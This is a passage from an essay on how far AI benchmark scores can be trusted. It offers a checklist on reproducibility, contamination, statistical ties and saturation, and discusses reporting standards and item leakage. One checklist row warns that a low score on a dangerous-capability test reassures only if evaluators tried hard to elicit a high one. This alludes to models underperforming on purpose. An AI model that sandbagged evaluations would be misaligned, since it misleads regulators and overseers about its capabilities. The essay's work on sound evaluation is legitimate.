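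This calculation fails for some high scores. For example, 95 percent on the new test would correspond to an impossible 110 percent on the old one. The calculation also requires the two tests to measure roughly the same ability. Evaluators should do the overlapping runs before the old benchmark is retired, because developers eventually withdraw older models.

### A checklist for relying on a score

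Somebody who has to decide whether to rely on a benchmark score can ask these questions:

| Question | If the answer is no, or nobody knows |
|---|---|
| Do the items cover what I want to know? | Narrow the conclusion to what they do cover |
| Are the model version, harness, tools and token budget public? | Don't compare the score with scores from other set-ups |
| Has somebody with no stake in the result reproduced it? | Treat it as the developer's own figure, especially for agents |
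| Is the lead larger than about two standard errors? | Treat the models as tied |
| Has anyone audited a random sample of items, including ones that models pass? | Ignore leads of a few points |
| Do the scores hold up on new items? | Be wary if the test was public before the model's training ended |
| Can the test still separate the best models? | Use a harder test to choose between them |
| Do other tests of the same ability, in other formats, agree? | Don't generalise beyond this test |
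| Has anyone compared recent scores with results outside the test? | Don't use the score to estimate how much work the model can do |
| If a low score is meant to reassure, did the evaluators try hard to get a high one? | Don't treat the score as evidence of safety |
| Is there a public record of corrections and versions? | Check that the scores come from the same version |

Few scores will pass every test, and not every decision requires one that does. A programmer choosing between two cheap coding assistants can try both, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous can't, and should pay particular attention to the question about low scores.

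### Costs, empty compliance and leaks

Reporting settings should add little work, because the evaluation program usually stores them anyway. Every Eval Ever automatically converts logs from three common evaluation programs, and STREAM comes with a three-page template. The objection that such rules cost too much is stronger for audits as thorough as OpenAI's, which few university teams could afford. If every benchmark needed such an audit before publication, companies might end up writing nearly all benchmarks.

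Sharing results could also save money, but only if someone would otherwise have rerun the tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on the price of the model.

A more serious worry is that people will fill in checklists without improving their measurements. Bean and colleagues' first recommendation is to define the phenomenon being measured, but their own reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper had done so, so a conference would struggle to enforce that rule consistently. It could easily check less important details, such as whether a paper states the sampling temperature.

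SWE-bench Verified went through unusually careful screening, but many of its tests were still unfair. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. Reporting rules are useful mainly because they let other people find faults, so they achieve little if nobody checks.

Disclosure can also leak test items. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example question preserves most of the benefit of keeping a benchmark private. Item-level results are harder to share safely because the Every Eval Ever file format requires the text of each question. A paired comparison requires only a code for each item and whether each model answered it correctly, so a version of the format without the text would suit private benchmarks better.

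Ganhotra's audit trail has a similar drawback. If an auditor reveals that a hidden test requires a function called `get_annotation`, future models may learn the name in training. The best solution is to add the requirement to the task description, which also makes the test fair.

### Signs of changed practice

Developers have become somewhat more open about contamination. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 marked its SWE-Bench Pro score with a warning about memorisation. Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies still reported the scores, and both announcements included results from internal benchmarks that outsiders can't check. On OpenAI's "Expert-SWE", for instance, GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent and its predecessor 68.5 percent, but OpenAI did not disclose what the test contains.

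These changes are hard to attribute to any particular standard. Reed and colleagues examined model reports published before STREAM, so those reports can't show its effect. The international network's use of the checklist by Bean and colleagues shows that one set of guidelines has influenced another, but not that evaluators follow either.

Several existing counts could serve as baselines. For example, Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16 percent of benchmark papers, and in spring 2025 seven STREAM criteria were not met by any report. Repeating these counts in a few years would show whether reporting has improved, but it would take new audits of benchmark items to find out whether the benchmarks themselves have.
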